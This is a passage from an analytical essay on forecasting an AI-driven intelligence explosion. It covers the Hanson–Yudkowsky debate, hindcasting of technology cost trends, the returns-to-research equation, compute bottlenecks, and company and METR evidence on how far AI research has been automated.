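Yudkowsky also doubted that good ideas are so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion. He admitted he might be underestimating the economists. Hanson asked what Yudkowsky was concluding from one unrealistic model, and whether he meant that his own concepts were just as good. The question was reasonable, because finding a fault in a rival's concept does not test one's own.

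His second example was Moore's law. In the past data, computing power rises with calendar time, but also with investment in factories and research, and with the total time researchers have spent thinking and experimenting. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky noted that direct measurements can't show whether computing power follows researchers' time or the number of orbits Mars has completed, because the two rise together as long as humans do the research at a constant speed.

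To see how the readings differ, suppose that computing power and the research budget have both doubled every 18 months. The researchers then become software that runs ten times as fast, and their company freezes the budget. The table shows the factor by which computing power grows under each reading.

| What drives computing power | Past three years | First 18 months after the change | First three years after the change |
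|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Size of the research budget | 4 | 1 (no growth) | 1 (no growth) |
| Researchers' working time | 4 | 1,024 | About a million |

The last two rows are too simple. A company with a flat budget would still learn something, and a millionfold gain would require experiments and factories to speed up along with the researchers. But all three readings fit the past perfectly, so showing that Moore's law held for decades does not test whichever reading a forecast uses. Yudkowsky's preference for the reading about researchers' time is sensible, but it came from what he knew about causes rather than from the data.

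Better data could help if the possible drivers had changed independently. Yudkowsky imagined such a case, in which Intel's engineers had the computers of ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, computers six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast.

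Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not drawn a clear line between a tremendous effect and a small one. A forecaster can measure the effect instead. Ten years of Moore's law makes computers about 100 times as powerful. If that shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, then each doubling of the engineers' computing power speeds up their work by less than 1%. Yudkowsky's figures were guesses, and he invited anyone at Intel to correct him. Companies sometimes lose funding or suddenly gain better equipment, and records of what happened next would be a much better test than another smooth curve.

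People who agree on a concept may still apply it differently. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the whole brain's job with 10 trillion calculations per second. Yudkowsky thought that Moravec spent much more effort on this figure than on how to turn it into a date, and said that by Moravec's calculations AI should have arrived by about 2008. A reader replied that Moravec had predicted human-level machines by 2028, and that 2008 was only when someone with ten million dollars might have bought the hardware.

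Both dates fit the same trend. Getting the computing power of a ten-million-dollar machine for a thousand dollars takes about 13 doublings in computing power per dollar, or about 20 years at 18 months per doubling. So a forecaster could be right about both Moore's law and the brain and still be off by 20 years because they chose the wrong machine. The forecast could also be wrong if computing power alone is not enough.

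### How much vetting is enough

Yudkowsky asked who decides when a concept counts as vetted. He asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have gone differently if computers had become able to run a human-equivalent researcher in 1970, and whether hundreds of researchers had validated the concepts behind the answer. Hanson pointed to his paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which used one of the simplest growth models to study an economy with computer-based workers. He called it an early and crude attempt.

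Yudkowsky objected that the paper left out minds faster than human ones. It added cheap machine workers to a standard model, and he asked how many new assumptions such a model could take before it stopped being standard. If Hanson could add one, Yudkowsky thought he should be allowed to add faster researchers, which he considered a smaller change. He asked for a criterion that Hanson could state and apply to both sides. Otherwise, "unvetted" might just mean a model whose results Hanson disliked.

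Hanson replied that there was no clear line. People have vetted some concepts more thoroughly than others, and some new applications are further than others from the cases used to vet the concept, so confidence should depend on both. He also defended his simple model, saying that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that changes only thinking speed holds the rest constant.

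Yudkowsky thought the combined quantity hid the main issue, because adding people and adding time have different effects. A hundred times as many researchers can't do in one year what the original team would do in a hundred, since each generation of ideas builds on the last. Someone with computers a hundred times as fast could use them to add researchers, add time, or do some of each, so the effect should be at least as strong as speeding up time by a factor of 100. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently from their number.

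He was right that vetting comes in degrees, but he could still decide for himself how far each new case was from the old ones, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. A reader in the same discussion suggested something closer to a criterion. People can apply a concept to a new case if it differs from earlier cases only in ways that those cases differed from each other. By this standard, people can use growth economics to predict a good deal about the effects of having more researchers, but much less about the effects of having faster ones. Yudkowsky's alternative doesn't meet the standard either, since nobody had data on faster researchers.

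In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, Yudkowsky wrote that he felt slightly less nervous about leaving vetted concepts behind when, among other conditions, he had a disjunctive argument, meaning several separate reasons of which any one would be enough. If five independent reasons each have a 20% chance of being right, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. But if all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance may be no better than 20%. He also tested his predictions by asking himself what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it. This is a good habit, but only the forecaster can tell whether the answers are honest.

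### Hindcasting

A hindcast tests a method on the past while hiding the outcome from it. It works like this:

1. Collect figures over time for many cases, such as the yearly cost of each of several technologies.
2. Choose a past year and hide everything after it.
3. Fit the forecasting rule to the earlier years and use it to forecast the later ones.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened, keeping separate records of the errors at one year ahead, two years ahead and so on.
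5. Repeat this from other starting years and for other cases, then run rival rules on the same data.

The largest example here is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which used cost data on 53 technologies. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test a rule on a single technology, so they pooled the errors from all 53. They chose cost because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies.

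Cost trends differ widely between technologies. After adjusting for inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen by a factor of two or three, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond therefore gave each technology its own rate of change and level of noise, but assumed they all follow the same kind of random process.

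Farmer and Lafond compared two versions of Moore's law, which in its general form holds that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The usual version fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treats departures from the line as temporary. Their version, a random walk with drift, starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change. Suppose a cost has been falling 10% a year and is now $80, although the line puts it at $100. The line predicts $90 next year, and the random walk predicts $72. They found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

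Another rival is Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several rules on very similar data, and that Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first place. But the two laws can make the same predictions. If cost falls 20% whenever cumulative production doubles, and it doubles every two years, both laws predict a 20% fall every two years. If cumulative production slows to doubling every four years, Moore's law still predicts a 20% fall every two years, while Wright's law predicts one every four. So even with a hindcast on dozens of technologies, a forecaster may not be able to tell whether time or production drives progress.

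What a hindcast can measure well is how quickly forecasts go wrong. In the random walk, each year brings a new shock, and the shocks add up. The forecaster also has to estimate the yearly rate of change from limited data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K* on a logarithmic scale, and the forecaster has seen *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error after *τ* years is

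*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the rate. For a technology with a *K* of 0.15 and 20 yearly changes on record, the actual cost should fall within the following factor of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Typical error factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 |

At 20 years, the two terms are equal. For a measure of AI progress with only four yearly changes, they would be equal after four years, so forecasters should be careful about extending short trends. Farmer and Lafond also fitted the errors in their data better by letting one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens the band further. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites another result, in which the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the horizon, typically by 2.5% a year. If so,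 the error itself eventually grows with the square of the horizon, faster than the random walk implies. Under either result, a forecaster should attach a wider margin of error to 2040 than to next year.

Solar modules show how wide a realistic error band can be. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. At that rate, they would cost about 14 cents per watt in 2030. Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price. They treat the errors as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, which makes the band symmetrical on that scale, so there should also be about a 5% chance of a price below 2.3 cents. The 90% band therefore runs from about 2.3 cents to 82 cents, a 36-fold range.

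This is a wide band for a technology with such a strong trend, but planners can use it to judge how much to trust the central figure. Expert opinion often gives them no way to do that. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They also cite studies showing that bands are too narrow when forecasters judge a rule by its fit to the data they used to build it.

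Some technologies in the data changed trend suddenly, and the measured errors include the effects of these changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. This supports extending a trend with a wide error band while its usual causes continue. But these trends depended on human researchers, so the error rates do not cover a break caused by replacing them. The sample may also be too favourable, because people are more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that succeed.

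A forecaster can put Hanson's growth modes through a rough version of the same test. Without the industrial mode, two speed-ups remain, 152-fold for hunting and 246-fold for farming. Dividing farming's 909-year doubling time by each gives forecasts of 6.0 and 3.7 years for the industrial doubling time. Hanson's preferred model puts it at 6.3 years, so both forecasts would have been too fast, the first only slightly.

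However, Hanson chose the number of modes and fitted them all together, using data that included the industrial era. A proper hindcast would have to make those choices without the later figures. His other model fits almost as well, but its first industrial mode doubles every 58 years, so a forecast that assumed a speed-up similar in size to the earlier ones would have been at least ten times too fast. The success therefore depends on choosing the model in which the last speed-up resembles the earlier ones, and someone in 1700 could not have known to choose it.

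### What a deep theory owes

Hindcasts need numbers, and many theories about AI don't produce any. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem with Yudkowsky in a 2021 written conversation that they later published. Yudkowsky was using expected utility theory, which is closely related to his idea of optimisation, to predict how very capable AI systems would behave. An agent that follows the theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what the theory had already predicted successfully.

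Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, in which brains that had evolved for life on the savanna took people to the Moon. Ngo answered that he was asking for successful predictions, not general evidence. Yudkowsky said such predictions were rare because people had usually predicted the same things already for simpler reasons. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. A critic can dismiss that as common sense, even though, in Yudkowsky's view, no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. His example from expected utility was that someone will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money.

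Ngo thought this was too easy. People who see a theory fit known data well tend to overestimate how much the data support it, and he considered predictions that could turn out false almost the only reliable protection. He agreed that fitting past data counts for something, but he expected a deep theory to also produce some surprises. His example was probability theory, where the central limit theorem has many applications.

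Yudkowsky asked whether he could then count every useful algorithm that relies on expected utility in his favour, though he thought this would be too easy a win. Ngo found such examples better than nothing but not very satisfying. Yudkowsky answered more seriously that there are only two major cases of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and people have already seen both. He said a forecaster who refuses to reason from them will just use some other theory without admitting it. Ngo replied that having so few cases made the lack of successful predictions about them more worrying.

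Suppose someone considers a theory and its rival equally likely. If an observation had a 90% chance under the theory and a 30% chance under the rival, it makes the theory three times as likely as the rival. If it had a 90% chance under both, they remain equally likely. The calculation doesn't depend on when the observation was made, so Yudkowsky was right that old data can be good evidence. But once people know what happened, they find it hard to say what the rival would have predicted, or whether they would have derived the same prediction from their own theory. That is why Ngo wanted predictions made in advance. Most theories of human behaviour also predict that people will look for ways round a costly regulation, so that example is only weak evidence for expected utility in particular.

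Yudkowsky said that he did adjust his confidence, and that he would speak much more firmly if he were applying thermodynamics to a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who makes a best guess at which way is north without pretending to have a map. He also accused his critics of applying the standard selectively. When Ngo later asked where he most disagreed with Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from its theories too. He thought much of the essay explained why those theories shouldn't have to fit even the known facts about human evolution.

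He was right to want one standard for both sides. If a theory has made no successful predictions that its rivals would have missed, a forecaster can still use it to suggest possibilities, but shouldn't rely on it to assign a probability close to 0 or 100%. This applies to expected utility, and to gradual progress when someone extends it to machines that do their own research.

People could test verbal theories more fairly with a kind of hindcast. Someone who knows the theory but not the outcome would get the facts of an old case up to a certain date and write down what the theory implies. A second person would do the same separately, and a third would use a rival theory. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a person can make any theory seem to fit the past by deriving predictions from it incorrectly, and Ngo answered that whether Yudkowsky had derived his own correctly was the point in dispute. If two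 people who understand a theory apply it to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions, their forecasts come from their own judgement, and the theory deserves no credit when one of them is right.

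## Check that the causes behind the pattern also operate in AI research

A pattern can pass every test on past data and still fail in a new setting, as economists learned from unemployment and inflation. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment was usually low in years when prices rose quickly, and a hindcast in 1965 would have found little wrong with this pattern. Some policymakers concluded that they could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, unemployment and inflation rose together. The usual explanation is that workers and firms had come to expect rising prices and allowed for them in wages, so inflation no longer gave firms a reason to hire.

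The Lucas critique warns about this kind of failure, in which new conditions change the behaviour behind a pattern. Yudkowsky used the critique in 2013 to argue against the outside view, reasoning that AI systems would replace the human researchers whose behaviour produced the growth trends.

Yudkowsky proposed modelling the causes beneath a trend, so that a forecaster can change one of them and work out what follows. In chess, for example, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. A player with that lead should score about 95% against the other. Someone who looked only at hardware would have expected slow progress, because with a fixed program, each equal gain in playing strength requires multiplying the computing power. Yudkowsky suggested treating progress in chess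 as the result of both computing power and the time engineers spend on the programs, which lets a forecaster ask what would happen with different engineers.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's test for analogies provides a procedure for this check. The forecaster names the causal relation that produced the outcome in the source case, then asks whether each part of it is present in the target. Similarities that play no part in the relation don't support the analogy, and the analogy can fail if one essential part is missing. If a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by acting on a certain receptor, it matters whether humans have that receptor and whether the drug reaches it. Differences that don't affect how the drug works, such as humans' lack of tails, are irrelevant.

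Growth economics is a good candidate for the test, because economists have written its causal relation down.

| Part of the causal relation | In a growing economy | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Research produces improvements | People do the research | People and AI systems do it together |
| Ideas get harder to find | At rates economists have estimated for several industries | At an uncertain rate |
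| Improvements add to research effort | Over generations, as better technology supports more people | Within months, if AI systems can do the work |
| Everything else that research needs grows too | Equipment and markets grew along with the number of researchers | Computing power stays roughly fixed in a software-driven explosion |

The first part is clearly present. The other three need numbers.

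### The research equation

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *S* be research input, the effective number of researchers. Jones's model of growth then becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

The constant *c* only sets the scale. *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

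If *β* is positive and the number of researchers stays constant, progress slows. For progress to stay steady, *S*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*, so *A* doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of cumulative research input. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research, or *r*.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *S* gives

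growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

with the proportion absorbed into *c*. The growth rate rises as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if *r* is greater than 1. GovAI points out that this substitution is straightforward when better software means cheaper copies of the same AI. If it means a more capable AI instead, the forecaster has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which is questionable.

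Two invented cases show how much the pace of efficiency doublings depends on *r*. In both, *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, *β* is two-thirds, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), so the next one takes about 0.79 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, *β* is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last.

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.7 |
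|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| Tenth | 3 weeks | 7 years |
| All ten, for software about 1,000 times as efficient | 26 months | 27 years |

In the first case, the doubling times never add up to more than 29 months, however many there are, so the equation gives infinite efficiency at that date. Physical limits on computation would end the process before then by pushing *r* below 1. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, and the size of the explosion depends on that as much as on *r*. If these limits stopped growth in the first case after three doublings, software would have become eight times as efficient in about 15 months. The second case would take 25 months to reach the same efficiency, which is slower but not drastically different.

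### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It compared research effort with progress in several fields, including farming, drug development and computer chips, and found that sustaining the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. For chips, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

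People sometimes cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it shows only that *β* is positive. Over roughly 40 years, transistor density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That gives chips an *r* of about 5. So if better chips had added to the chip industry's research effort in proportion, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting much harder to find. What the chip industry lacked was the third part of the causal relation. (The figure of 5 flatters the researchers somewhat. GovAI notes that this kind of estimate measures research in money, which pays for equipment as well as people, and that *r* for labour alone would be lower.)

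For software, Eth and Davidson argued from past data in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. Ho and Whitfill later estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and GovAI reports that their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. GovAI put averages of their figures into the research equation, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and found that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

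These central estimates are on the explosive side of 1, but they are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Too narrow a definition of the subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed, and too broad a one includes people who didn't. Either mistake distorts *r* if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

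The equation may also not hold outside the range of its data. It has fitted growth of a few percent a year in ordinary industries, but an intelligence explosion would mean growth many times faster with a far larger research force. Some problems have to be solved in order, and adding researchers doesn't help much with those.

### How researchers measure software progress

Analysts can't observe software efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from more training compute and credit the rest to software. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth left over after accounting for workers and machines. If analysts overestimate the contribution of compute, they will therefore underestimate software progress, and vice versa.

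One such mistake is selection bias, which arises because labs don't choose their computing power at random. Suppose that software efficiency doubles and training compute quadruples every year, and that a model's score rises by one point each time either doubles. Scores then rise by three points a year. To find out how much of this is due to compute, an analyst compares two models from the same year, one trained with 16 times as much compute as the other. If the two labs have equally good software, the scores differ by four points, and the analyst correctly credits compute with one point per doubling.

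But if the bigger lab also has software that is twice as efficient, the gap is five points, and compute appears to be worth 1.25 points per doubling. The yearly quadrupling of compute seems to account for 2.5 of the three points, and software seems to improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year, rather than the true factor of two. If the smaller lab has the better software instead, the gap is three points, compute appears to be worth 0.75 points per doubling, and software seems to improve by a factor of four a year.

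The bias could plausibly go either way, because rich labs can hire the best researchers, while labs with few chips have more reason to use them efficiently. The direction greatly affects the forecast because *r* is proportional to the measured number of doublings. In this example, *r* would be five times as high under the second mistake as under the first.

Published estimates differ widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite rates of threefold a year for the initial training of language models, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building them. They also report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

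The remainder also includes gains that were possible only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better software helps only until it matches the available compute. With 100 units of compute, raising software quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. If real software is anything like this, past data would lead us to overestimate what research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

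This is the Lucas critique applied to AI labs, since the software trend comes from a period when compute was growing fast. But the critique can also weaken the sceptic's case. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have reason to look for other methods, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past data would then understate what it could find. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, and including them could raise *r*.

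### Whether computing power would hold research back

An AI company that automated its research could suddenly have millions of automated researchers. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, and GovAI's range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. But these automated researchers would have roughly the same chips for experiments as the few thousand people who work at such companies now.

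How much this would hold them back depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year. Adding researchers will keep helping if they can pick better experiments or learn nearly as much from small ones. If every idea needs a large experiment, the company can test only 100 ideas a year, however good its researchers are.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which a company increases its use of one input relative to another when the first becomes 1% cheaper by comparison. When *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits what the company can do.

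In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each possibility implies if AI systems can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. If *σ* is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that *r* exceeds 1. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

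They then tried to estimate *σ* from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could look at how far the companies shifted from people to computing power. They got a *σ* of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

Then they changed one assumption. They measured the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run instead of its raw computing power, because useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do. The estimate became −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. This is another case of underconstraint, because the same 27 observations support either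 answer, and whether an explosion is possible depends on what the forecaster counts as the input.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They admit that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with only about 10% of its research and development compute going to final training runs and the rest, about nine times as much, to experiments. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but I wouldn't put much weight on either value of *σ* until someone has better data.

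An intermediate assumption is that *σ* is exactly 1, which makes compute neither a strict limit nor fully replaceable. Each input then has a fixed weight, and adding researchers alone yields only their share of the full return. According to a summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a weight of about two-thirds for compute cuts effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. Dividing central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by three would give 0.4 to 0.6, so even this moderate assumption would be enough to prevent self-accelerating progress.

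Complements could still allow a large speed-up before compute became the limit. Davidson gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which *σ* is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, because research input could not rise any further. The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to *σ*. If *σ* were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, the same formula would allow only a doubling. Davidson also quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other.

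Some of the disagreement is about whether better software relieves the shortage. A more efficient training method reduces the compute each experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson think workarounds exist for experiments that need a lot of it. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same method lets the company train a more powerful frontier model on the same chips, so the experiments that matter get more demanding at the same rate, and the ratio of experiments to frontier runs doesn't improve. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at the frontier. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs in some cases, but only the labs could test whether this would work for the kinds of idea that matter most.

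A company could also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This loop is already operating, but it depends on investors, factories and electricity, so it is much slower than a change in software.

### Work that stays slow

Tasks that AI can't do could limit a large AI workforce, as could a shortage of chips. If a research project takes people 100 hours, ten of them on tasks that AI can't do, and AI does the other 90 hours' work instantly, the project still takes ten hours. Running the AI more cheaply wouldn't shorten it further, but a more capable AI that could instantly do half of the remaining work would cut it to five hours.

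*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this distinction into a formal model. One parameter sets how much each technological advance increases the work AI does per unit of compute, and another sets how much each advance shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A forecaster who uses the research equation without this distinction assumes that the share is already zero. The paper leaves out bottlenecks from experiments and training runs, so it can't show that capability gains would be enough.

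The same problem can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI can improve only one of two processes that a model needs. If each uses half of the computing power, making the first use almost none at most doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI could improve the second process too. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most with tasks where it can easily check results, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing a new type of model. They also think that AI progress could accelerate on narrow tasks like these well before it does on the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

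Training also takes time, and GovAI reports that a large training run can last three months or more. In the case above where *r* is 1.5, every doubling from the fifth onwards takes less than three months, so a company that had to train each generation from scratch couldn't keep to the schedule. A company might instead keep improving one model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to train new ones faster. GovAI considers it unclear how much progress these approaches would allow.

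### How strong the loop is now

Companies have automated only part of their research, so the fully automated case doesn't describe the present. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring the strength of a feedback loop that is already running by adding a windfall and seeing how much growth speeds up. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year has used income to raise income, but the effect ends there. An unexpected $10,000 would make a lasting difference only if that person regularly reinvested a good part of what they received. For an AI company, the windfall would be a better model, and the measure would be how much faster its research went.

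Cunningham and colleagues quantify this. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and wants to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate (METR, 2026). The researchers define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Progress would accelerate in this way if the product of three quantities were above 1: the returns to research, the rise in research input that comes from more capable AI, and the rise in capability that comes from more efficient software.

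They estimated the returns to research, *r*, by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both had been roughly tripling each year, which gave an *r* of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that it rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the amount of computation used, multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. With an *r* of 1, research input has to double each time efficiency doubles, so it has to rise by about 15% for each point on the index.

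Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the present figure. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%, which would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which is 2 to 4% per point by the same calculation.

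This is the most direct estimate so far, and it suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. That result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates, though. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as one of the estimates they cite has it, and inputs only threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. They assume that inputs tripled partly because the estimate of software progress dates from 2024. Inputs have probably grown faster since the rise of coding agents, and nobody outside the companies knows the current numbers.

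An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the gain had gone from two times to four times over only the last four points, each of those points would have raised it by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing, so their result describes 2025 and early 2026 better than it describes the next model.

Most of the evidence for an increase comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a change from chatbots that wrote code snippets for people to copy, to agents that write and edit whole files. The table compares METR's figures with some of the company figures that Cunningham and colleagues and GovAI report.

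| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI writes | From a few percent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| How often AI makes a better research decision than a human researcher | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic, self-reported |
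| Productivity gain from AI | About four times | Anthropic's staff, by their own estimate |
| Share of research compute that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI, self-reported |
| Productivity gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |
| Improvements that AI agents find in a small training run | Cheap gains at first, then almost none | METR's own test |

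Self-reported figures have some value because the companies have data that nobody else has. But most of the figures in the table measure activity, while the equation depends on results. Eight times as many lines of code may not contain eight times as many useful ideas. The figures for research decisions are more relevant, because choosing well would let a lab get by with fewer experiments.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company was willing to give up computing power for AI research labour. It's hard to say more without the starting share, because a 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. The increase is also awkward to cite as evidence of acceleration, because it means that research input was growing much faster than before. Unless software progress sped up to match, the measured value of *r* was falling.

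Heavier use also doesn't mean that AI can do all of the research. GovAI notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

METR's test is informative despite its modest results, because it measured improvements that people could check. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that METR estimated each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave each of six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000.

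The agents made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to human labour held up much better. Agents that make the easy improvements and then stall would give a company a one-off gain, like the single bond, rather than a loop. Still, the agents started from a version that people had already spent years improving, and a contest over one small model may not represent work inside a large lab.

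The companies could provide much better evidence without giving away how their models work. They could publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, or randomly give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same chips, with twice the chips and the same researchers, and with twice of both. If the first answer is close to the third, the shortage of chips matters much less than sceptics think.

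## Score the forecasts these concepts have already produced

Some of the concepts used to forecast AI are old enough to have a track record. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky made many claims about what AI would look like before any intelligence explosion, and other forecasters have since published models with dates and growth rates. Forecasters can check these claims now, although few are stated in a way that makes checking easy.

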